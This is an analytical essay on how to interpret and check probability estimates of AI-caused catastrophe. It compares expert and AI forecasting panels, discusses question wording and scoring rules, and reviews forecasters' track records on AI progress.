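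The 23% is weaker support than it appears because it is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. The institute originally reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected. The prediction is also more than a year old. If panelists now thought rapid progress had a 50% chance and kept their scenario figures, their overall estimate for 2030 would have to be at least 0.54%, nearly double the published 0.3%.

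Medians also don't have to satisfy the averaging rule, even if every panelist's own figures do. Suppose three experts see no risk if progress is slow. Ana puts the chance of rapid progress at 10% and the risk of catastrophe under rapid progress at 10%, so her overall figure is 1%. Ben's figures are 50% and 10%, which give 5% overall. Carla's are 90% and 1%, which give 0.9%. The median chance of rapid progress is 50% and the median risk under it is 10%. Multiplying these gives 5%, but the median overall figure is 1%. A reader who divided that 1% by the 10% median risk would conclude that the group gave rapid progress a 10% chance, when its median was 50%.

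A sound test must compare each respondent's own answers. The institute made one such comparison, dividing each person's estimate of catastrophic risk from AI by their estimate for all causes. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. The median estimates of AI risk were 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, which leaves about 5% for all other causes in either case. The overall medians, 10% for all causes and 5% for AI, also leave 5%. The experts apparently don't expect rapid AI progress to make other disasters much more or less likely.

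But none of this shows whether the overall level of the probabilities is right. If every probability of catastrophe in the table were five times as high, the implied weights would be the same, but the panel would be predicting a 25% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100.

### Differences between groups

Two forecasters can disagree and each be coherent, but they can't both be close to the truth if their figures are far apart. A straight line between the LEAP experts' medians for 2030 and 2050 gives about a 0.8% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by the end of 2036. The same method gives about 2.1% for AIRO, the four AI models. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction, a narrower event, at more than 10% over nearly the same period. That is at least 12 times the first estimate and almost five times the second.

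The straight line is only a guess about the path, but no other path would close the gap with LEAP, because its experts' figure would be 2% even if all the risk they see before 2050 fell before 2036. Interpolating the panel's rapid scenario gives 2.2% by 2036, so a typical LEAP expert who became certain of rapid progress would still give an estimate far below Hubinger's.

The gap is probably much wider for extinction. In the persuasion tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, which suggests that about 18% of such catastrophes would kill everyone. If that ratio also held for LEAP's experts and for 2036, their 0.8% would imply about a 0.15% chance of extinction, roughly a seventieth of Hubinger's figure.

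Forecasters disagree more, in relative terms, about extinction than about catastrophe in general. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that the tournament's domain experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. The experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and nearly three times as likely to cause extinction if it happened. Anyone explaining a high extinction figure should therefore look for both differences.

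LEAP's experts and AIRO's models give similar estimates of the risk from causes other than AI, but the models' median for AI risk by 2050 is three times the experts'. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, subtracting the AI medians from the medians for all causes leaves 2.2% for the experts and 2.5% for the models by 2050, and 5% and 6.7% by 2100.

AIRO's remainders change strangely over time, though. They imply a risk from causes other than AI of 0.03% in the first twelve months, about 0.18% a year from then until the end of 2030, and 0.09% a year over the following two decades. A low first figure makes some sense, because a war or pandemic that begins late in the year may not have killed a tenth of humanity by the deadline. The halving of the yearly risk after 2030 is harder to explain. The calculation uses medians, so this pattern doesn't show that any one model made an error,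 but it is a good reason not to read much into small differences between AIRO's estimates for different deadlines.

AIRO's forecasts that assume faster progress need even more caution because they are conditional. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

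Figures from similar groups in different years can also clash. In 2022 superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance overall and a 1% chance if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Both figures can be right only if the chance of it arriving by 2070 is at most 38%. A year later, the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises gave an 80% chance that comparably powerful systems would be feasible by 2070. Combined with the 1% figure, that implies an overall risk of at least 0.8%, more than twice the 2022 estimate. The two exercises defined powerful AI differently and didn't necessarily involve the same people. Still, anyone quoting the 0.38% today should ask whether the 2022 forecasters would still consider powerful AI so unlikely.

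A narrow definition of catastrophe can make people's estimates understate how worried they are. In the adversarial collaboration, an "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. One commenter objected that this covers only about a quarter of the AI takeover risk they expect, because a takeover need not shrink the population or economy that much. If the worried participants had all shared this view, their median estimate of 20% for existential catastrophe would have implied about an 80% chance of takeover.

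The highest recent figure also covers outcomes other than death. In a letter published in November, Nikola Jurkovic of METR put the chance of humanity being destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030 close to even, unless developers deliberately slow down (Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*). LEAP's median for a global catastrophe by 2030 is 1% even with rapid progress. If Jurkovic agreed with the LEAP panel about mass deaths, disempowerment that left most people alive would have to account for nearly all of the roughly 50%. The figure also assumes no slowdown, so Jurkovic's unconditional estimate could be lower.

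Combining forecasts from many people hasn't removed such differences. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* notes that some aggregate forecasts of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten. It ends with its author's estimates, including a 50% risk from AI by 2100.

### Eighteen risks above 10%

The MIT Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues appears to contradict LEAP outright. The experts it surveyed gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of catastrophic harm from one or more of them would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

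LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If it happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, so the overall chance by 2031 is 0.62 × 0.25, or about 15%. The institute's summary could also mean that the overall chance by 2031 is one in four, but 25% is still far below 85%.

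Most of the difference comes from assuming that the risks are independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance that at least one risk would turn catastrophic, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, 21.5%, and would equal it if the outcomes overlapped as much as possible. So the figures to reconcile are 21.5% and about 15%.

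The definitions could account for the rest:

- **Deaths.** The Delphi study required more than a million deaths, 20,000 times LEAP's threshold. This should have made its figures lower.
- **Money.** Both set the threshold at $100 billion, but LEAP required an event. Gradual job losses or environmental damage might cost that much without any single event that LEAP would count.
- **Intangible harm.** The Delphi study also counted damage such as a global collapse of democracy, which LEAP did not.
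- **Precautions.** The 21.5% assumes that nobody takes additional precautions. With cost-effective ones, the highest figure for any risk is 12%, which is below LEAP's 15%.
- **Averages.** Saeri and colleagues published means, which a few very high answers can raise, and LEAP published medians.

The scale also had a gap between its levels. In the paper's summary, "severe" financial losses ran up to $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began above $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up or down. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds for different kinds may not be equivalent. They contrast their results with tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for disasters that kill 800 million people. If both sets of estimates are right, catastrophic harm from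 dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as likely as a disaster on that scale, so the study can't support a high estimate of extinction.

A lower damage threshold can also raise an estimate considerably. The question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The community prediction from 136 forecasters was 80%. That is more than five times LEAP's 15% for almost the same deadline, even though Metaculus set a higher threshold for deaths and counted only malfunctions. The two estimates are compatible only if nearly all the difference comes from incidents that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill fewer than 50 people.

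### What the wording does

Forecasters' answers can also change with the format of the question, even when the event stays the same. The persuasion tournament's organisers also asked the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. When they asked for a percentage, the median estimate was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million according to one account and 1 in 15 million according to another. Either way, the second format lowered the median by a factor of around a million.

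Because the organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the result doesn't show which change mattered more. It also doesn't show which answer is better. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because percentages with many zeros feel unnatural, while someone who has just read a list of one-in-a-million events may take it as a hint about what kind of answer to give. Karger said of such questions that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

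Specialists are probably less suggestible than the public, but they too saw figures that could have influenced their answers. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%.

The AI Impacts survey of researchers provides a cleaner test because it assigned the versions of its question at random. The general version asked about AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, while another asked only about cases where this happens because humans can't control advanced AI. The second version describes a narrower event, so its answers should have been lower, but its median was 10%, against 5% for the general version. Mentioning a specific mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

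Researchers' answers also differed little between deadlines. The median answer to the general question was 5% both with a 100-year limit and with no limit. That would be consistent if almost all the danger fell within the next century, but it could also mean that many people answer 5% without thinking much about the deadline.

Wording had an even larger effect on the survey's forecasts of AI progress. Researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For machines being able to fully take over every occupation, the combined answers didn't reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Someone who uses a timeline from this survey to calculate a ten-year risk could get very different results depending on which question they pick.

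### Why a list of causes raises the total

People usually give a higher total when they estimate an event's causes separately than when they estimate the event as a whole. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 that it occurs because people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind.

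In one study, Stanford students estimated how likely it was that a death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When the researchers split the question into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Estimates for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when split into accidents, homicides and others. The detailed estimates therefore added up to 126%, although the probabilities of all causes must total 100%.

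Splitting up the question raised the total for natural causes from 58% to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. It also raised the total for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, much further from the true figure of about 8%. A list can remind people of causes they had overlooked, but it can also lead them to give some weight to every item on it, however unlikely.

Both problems can affect estimates of AI risk. Someone asked for a single p(doom) may think only of a robot uprising and forget engineered pandemics. Someone working through Critch and Tsimerman's five categories might put 2% on each and arrive at 10%, when they would have said 3% if asked for the total directly. The MIT study's 24 headings could inflate estimates in the same way, because each expert saw a detailed description of a risk before estimating its harm.

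Forecasters can test themselves by estimating the probability of catastrophe both as a whole and as the sum of its possible causes. If the sum is higher, they should ask whether listing the causes reminded them of a real danger or just gave them more numbers to fill in. They should also list the ways humanity might avoid disaster, such as technical success, a treaty or a long delay in AI progress, because listing only the routes to one outcome makes that outcome seem more likely.

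### Fit with the holder's other beliefs

A person's estimate also has to be consistent with their beliefs about related questions. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and that only superintelligence could cause it, must think there is at least a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives in that time. If they think the chance of its arrival is 20%, they must also think that, if it arrives, there is at least a 50% chance it would kill everyone before the ten years are up.

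Low estimates also imply other beliefs that can be checked for consistency. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant areas. Even if all of their 0.12% risk came from worlds with such AI, the risk in those worlds would be only 0.13%. Yet they gave a 30% chance of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years. These beliefs are consistent only if AI that surpasses humans at nearly all work would be almost harmless this century and become dangerous much later, or if most of the outcomes they feared fall short of an existential catastrophe. A sceptic should be able to say which of these they believe.

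Comparing AI with other global risks can show what a forecaster's numbers mean in practice. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI. But when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, or assign 100 new researchers, they gave AI the largest share. These answers are consistent because the superforecasters considered AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and they may have thought it received too little funding. When they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, they gave nuclear weapons the most in their final answers.

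### Jobs, pensions and interest rates

What people do about AI risk depends on what they want and what they think they can change, as well as on how likely they think catastrophe is, so their conduct alone doesn't reveal that probability. Critics often infer from people's conduct that they don't believe their own figures. They may ask, for example, why Hubinger works for a company that builds AI if he thinks it has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. He may think that his research lowers the risk, or that other companies would build the same systems less carefully if Anthropic stopped. Coxon drew the opposite conclusion about what to do and resigned over what CBS News called similar concerns.

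A researcher can consistently believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years and still save for retirement. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether it still makes sense to invest in a pension. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, which reduces the expected value of savings about as much as an extra annual fee of one percentage point. For example, €100 growing at 4% a year becomes €148 after ten years. With a 10% chance that nobody is left to spend it, the expected value is €133, which most people would still consider worth having.

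The same test would be harder for someone who puts the risk at 50% by the end of 2030, which is around 16% a year. But even that person might save, because AI could eliminate their job without causing human extinction. Others might save less because they expect AI to make everyone rich. How much people save depends on all the futures they think possible, and their savings would matter least if humanity went extinct.

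Long-term interest rates reflect the decisions of millions of savers. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make the economy grow explosively, long-term real rates (rates after inflation) would be high. In either case people have less reason to save for the future, so borrowers would have to offer them more interest. Rates were low at the time, so the three concluded that investors didn't expect such AI within the next 30 years.

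The arithmetic used for the pension also gives the size of this effect. If lenders lose everything with probability P within T years, and nothing else changes, they need an extra yearly return of about −ln(1 − P)/T. Over ten years, that is 1.05 percentage points for a 10% chance, 0.1 points for 1%, and 0.01 points for 0.1%. Government borrowing, inflation and central bank policy regularly move rates by more than a tenth of a point, so interest rates can't show whether investors put the risk at 1% or 0.1%. Even a full percentage point would be hard to attribute to AI. Investors clearly don't put the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 at 50%, since that would add about 17 points.

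High interest rates wouldn't prove that investors feared extinction, because hopes of rapid growth raise them too. Fear of losing work to AI could make people save more, which would push rates down and offset some of the rise from either cause.

Even a clear market signal would only show what investors believe. Prices tend to be accurate when better-informed people can profit from correcting them, but correctly predicting extinction offers little profit. A worried investor can borrow now and spend the money before the catastrophe, but only as much as banks will lend. Shorting long-term bonds makes money only if other investors also become worried, and early enough to leave time to spend the profits.

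## Checking the forecaster's record

Consistent estimates can still be badly wrong, so anyone deciding whose estimates to trust also has to look at how the same forecasters did on other questions. That record helps only if a tendency to overestimate or underestimate very unlikely events would show up in their scores.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In these versions lower is better. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, introduces both with an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana. In a simplified version, three forecasters give Brazil a 60%, 90% and 100% chance of winning:

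| Forecast | Brier, Brazil wins | Brier, Brazil doesn't win | Log, Brazil wins | Log, Brazil doesn't win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is

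p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. If Brazil's true chance is 70%, this penalty averages 0.01 for the 60% forecast and 0.04 for the 90% forecast. Under the log score, the extra penalty is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), or about 0.02 and 0.15 respectively.

The two rules differ most for rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%. Compared with a forecast of 0.1%, a forecast of zero adds 0.000001 to the expected Brier penalty and a forecast of 0.3% adds 0.000004, so the person who called the event impossible gets the better Brier score on average. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the rule can't be trusted to pick the better of two forecasts, because it encourages people to predict very small or zero probabilities. Under the log score, a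 forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this penalty pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. But they point out in a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of their range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report about 5%, which is also the right probability for them to hold.

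Luck strongly affects the results of short forecasting contests. If every event in a tournament has a 50% chance, a player who always says 60% has a 16% chance of beating one who always says 50% after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400. MacKay won a university department's tournament for the 2010 World Cup by 0.002 Brier points over 64 matches. A convincing win would have needed a margin of about 0.02, so MacKay attributed the victory to luck.

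### Why overestimates of rare events barely show

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. The first might have the better record because they are slightly more accurate on everyday events, even if they overestimate the probability of every rare event by orders of magnitude.

To show how hard such a fault can be to detect, they invent two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They find that it would take about a hundred million questions with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

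Those numbers come from comparing F's average lead with the random variation in the scores. Let e be G's floor, here 0.01. Only a fraction e of the questions have a true probability p below the floor, and on all the others G is as good as F. On a question below the floor, G's expected extra cost under the log score is approximately

e − p + p ln(p/e).

This is close to e when p is near zero, falls to zero when p reaches e, and averages e/4. Only a fraction e of questions are affected, so F's lead over the whole set is e²/4 per question. Under the Brier score, G's extra penalty is (e − p)², which averages e²/3 on questions where p is below the floor and e³/3 over the whole set.

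The score on a single question has a variance of roughly 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). F's lead is distinguishable from noise only if it is larger than this. Ignoring constant factors, √(1/N) must fall to e² for the log score and e³ for the Brier score, so N must be about 1/e⁴ and 1/e⁶ respectively. With e = 0.01, that is about 10⁸ questions for the log score and 10¹² for the Brier score.

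The totals are huge only when F and G answer different questions. Most of the variation then comes from one of them getting easier questions or luckier outcomes. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores wherever they agree, and that variation disappears. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts this way, taking the difference between two forecasts' scores on each question.

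Applying their method to F and G gives much smaller numbers. What follows is this reference's own rough calculation. On a shared question with p below e, F gains about e − p on G if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(e/p) if it does. F's average gain is still e/4. The variance of the difference is about p × (ln(e/p))², which also averages e/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after n such questions, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations:

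n × e/4 = 1.645 × √(n × e/4), so n = 4 × 1.645²/e ≈ 10.8/e.

With a floor of 1%, that is about 1,100 questions if every question has a true probability below 1%. In the original mixture, only one question in a hundred has a true probability that low, so the total is 10.8/e², or about 108,000. The same steps for the Brier score give 8.1/e and 8.1/e², or roughly 800 and 80,000. These are approximations, partly because only about five of the 1,100 events would happen, so the totals wouldn't follow a bell curve closely.

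So the hundred million falls by a factor of about a thousand, and the trillion by more than ten million. But F and G are also unrealistic in agreeing exactly on every ordinary question. MacKay shows that if two people's forecasts typically differ by an amount d, the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation of up to d/√N. With a typical difference of ten percentage points, F's lead of e³/3 could take around 240 billion shared questions to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about ordinary tournaments, where the organisers average the scores from all the questions together. Scoring the rare events separately would solve most of the problem.

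The organisers would have to choose those questions before knowing the outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging people only on extreme events that happened can discredit even the most skilful forecasters, since someone who predicts disaster every time will look best. It also finds that scoring rules designed to emphasise extremes do little to help identify better forecasts.

### A tournament of rare events

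Suppose a tournament asked about hundreds of unlikely events in the coming year, such as coups, dam failures and the collapse of particular banks. One forecaster gives each event a 1% chance and another gives each a chance of one in a million. If 1% is right, the chance that none of 300 independent events happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred questions would therefore be enough to choose between the forecasters, and a single event would be strong evidence against the second one's estimates.

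Smaller differences between forecasts take far more questions to detect. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 simulated cases. Even when the higher forecast was exactly right, their test was inconclusive 70% of the time with the log score and 79% of the time with the Brier score.

Such a tournament could show whether people who say 1% usually mean something nearer 0.01%, which would help readers interpret a published p(doom). The questions would have to be fairly independent, because a hundred bank failures in one financial crisis are closer to one event than to a hundred. The tournament couldn't show that the winner's skill carries over to AI, because forecasters of coups and dam failures can start from long lists of past cases, and there is no such list for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to an excellent election forecaster who predicts,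 without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. A good record on elections would not make that prediction credible.

The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and co-authors accused Tetlock's research programme of pretending to measure extreme risks through "sports-like tournaments". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to measure such risks.

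### How forecasts of AI have turned out

The 2022 persuasion tournament was partly meant to find out whether people who forecast the short term accurately tend to share a particular view of long-term risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The largest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

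Both groups did badly on this question, with log scores of 3.8 and 2.5. Their forecasts for three other AI benchmarks were also too low. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' forecasts gives 65, meaning the results were 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That overstates the experts' advantage, because all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, and anyone wrong about that would get all four wrong.

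The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, and they were closer to the truth only in AI. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

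In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize each. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

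A few forecasts instead predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

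### From capability to catastrophe

These errors are a good reason to revise forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. A forecaster who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance should probably raise the first factor in a chain like the ten-year one, the chance that superintelligence arrives in that time. Benchmark scores have little bearing on the later factors, the chances of losing control and of everyone then dying. In the lower ten-year example, even raising the first factor to 100% would bring the total only to 0.5%.

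Faster progress could also raise the later factors, since it leaves less time to solve alignment or pass laws. But greater capability hasn't always had the consequences people expected. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology, yet they correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a 65% chance of catastrophe when he reviewed Carlsmith's argument, has forecast the technology unusually well. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that most of Kokotajlo's technical predictions came true, including chatbots that write out their reasoning and then become agents. His political and cultural predictions mostly failed. He had expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological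 camps, and he now says he was "probably just wrong" about AI changing people's political views.

This is one scenario by one person, but it covers five years, longer than most AI forecasts that have been scored. In these cases, a forecaster who was right about what AI could do overestimated the damage it would cause. The probability of catastrophe depends on both, and on how governments and companies respond. Nardo thinks their response is becoming more important and is much harder to predict by extrapolating past trends.

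The tournament provides a more general test. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. So far, the worried forecasters have been about as accurate as the sceptics. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability that he will at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

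### AI models as superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions that resolve fairly soon. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

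"Indistinguishable" means that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy. The comparison is also indirect, because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the original human sample and the newer models had no questions in common, so the benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty. The superforecasters and the models are therefore in the same situation as F and G, with the added risk that the adjustment is wrong.

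Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, raised further objections in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although research shows that they do better in teams. An earlier model's forecasts had also correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests copying. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that no entrant, human or AI, had clearly beaten those prices by August.

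A more direct comparison supports the claim of near-parity. Metaculus puts the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

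This record comes from questions that resolve soon, and it is also the basis for trusting AIRO's weekly estimates of catastrophe. For distant events, we can see whether forecasters agree but can't yet test whether they are right. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was close, and all three may have relied on the same published evidence.

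Models are known to be weak on conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if progress speeds up. About a year before Alexander wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander consulted thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now testing models on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with one thing changed, to see what the change causes.

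Skill with rare events is also untested, and ForecastBench's average scores could hardly reveal it. If an event is practically impossible, a model that gives it a 1% chance adds only 0.0001 to its Brier score on that question. When superforecasters still led the benchmark, they led by 0.017, which is 170 times as much. A model could therefore overestimate every such risk a hundredfold and still score about as well as the best humans.

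Leading human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, according to Alexander. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it seems to have solved one in September.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Long delays leave forecasters with little reason to work hard on their answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) name slow feedback in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as one reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to avoid this problem. The organisers ask two groups the same question and pay each forecaster according to how well they predict the other group's answers. The organisers can pay immediately, even if the question is about 2100.

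The method assumes that strangers will find it easiest to agree on the truth. A forecaster who expects the other group to study the evidence carefully can best predict its answer by studying the same evidence. When researchers tried this on questions with checkable answers, including the effects of Covid-19 policies, the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it assumes more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction by AI. Months of argument have barely moved either group's estimates, and if both groups make the same mistake, they earn as much as if both were right.

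In the 2022 tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's answers also tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This is some evidence for the low figures if the skill reflects good judgement generally. But people whose own views are close to the typical answer can guess it more easily, whether or not it is correct.

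The second assumption became harder to defend once the tournament's results were public. Anyone entering a similar contest can now look up the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI and expect others to do the same. A forecaster who believes the probability is 3%, but expects the other group to stay near 0.38%, will earn the most by answering 0.38%.

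## One number, a range, or separate measures of evidence

A forecaster who has studied AI for years and one who thought about it for a minute can both put the probability of catastrophe at 7%. No track record can yet show which of them to trust on this question, so readers would like the forecast itself to show how much evidence supports it. Some writers defend the single number, others would replace it with a range, and others would report the evidence for and against separately.

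Some critics want no number at all. A few days after Hubinger's post, the software engineer Jake Gold wrote in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that a percentage from a head of alignment sounds like an expert estimate based on data. Gold objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. He thinks researchers should warn the public and explain how things could go wrong without giving a percentage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also finds no standard method for calculating p(doom). According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, television viewers who hear "50/50" mistake it for a fact about the world.

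### The case for one number

Scott Alexander answers such objections in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines engineers who examine every plan for reaching Mars by 2050 and conclude that success is unlikely. A space agency might act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. Adding phrases such as "very unlikely" only produces a percentage scale with fewer steps and less agreement about what each step means.

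Numbers for one-off events can also be useful. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Over many decisions, an oil trader who relied on the team's figures would do better than one who used random numbers or added five points to every figure. Alexander sees no reason to deny that such a figure is the chance of the event. This argument is weaker for AI catastrophe, where forecasters have no comparable track record. Alexander accepts that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks a probability is still the clearest way to state such an opinion.

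People who refuse to give odds of a disaster still have to decide whether to guard against it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. On average, it pays for itself if the disaster has more than a 2% chance of happening. A company that rejects the precaution because "nobody can know" is acting as if the chance were below 2%. Nobody can challenge that judgement because the company never stated it. This argument shows that people should state odds, but not that the odds must be exact, because the decision only reveals which side of 2% the company is on.

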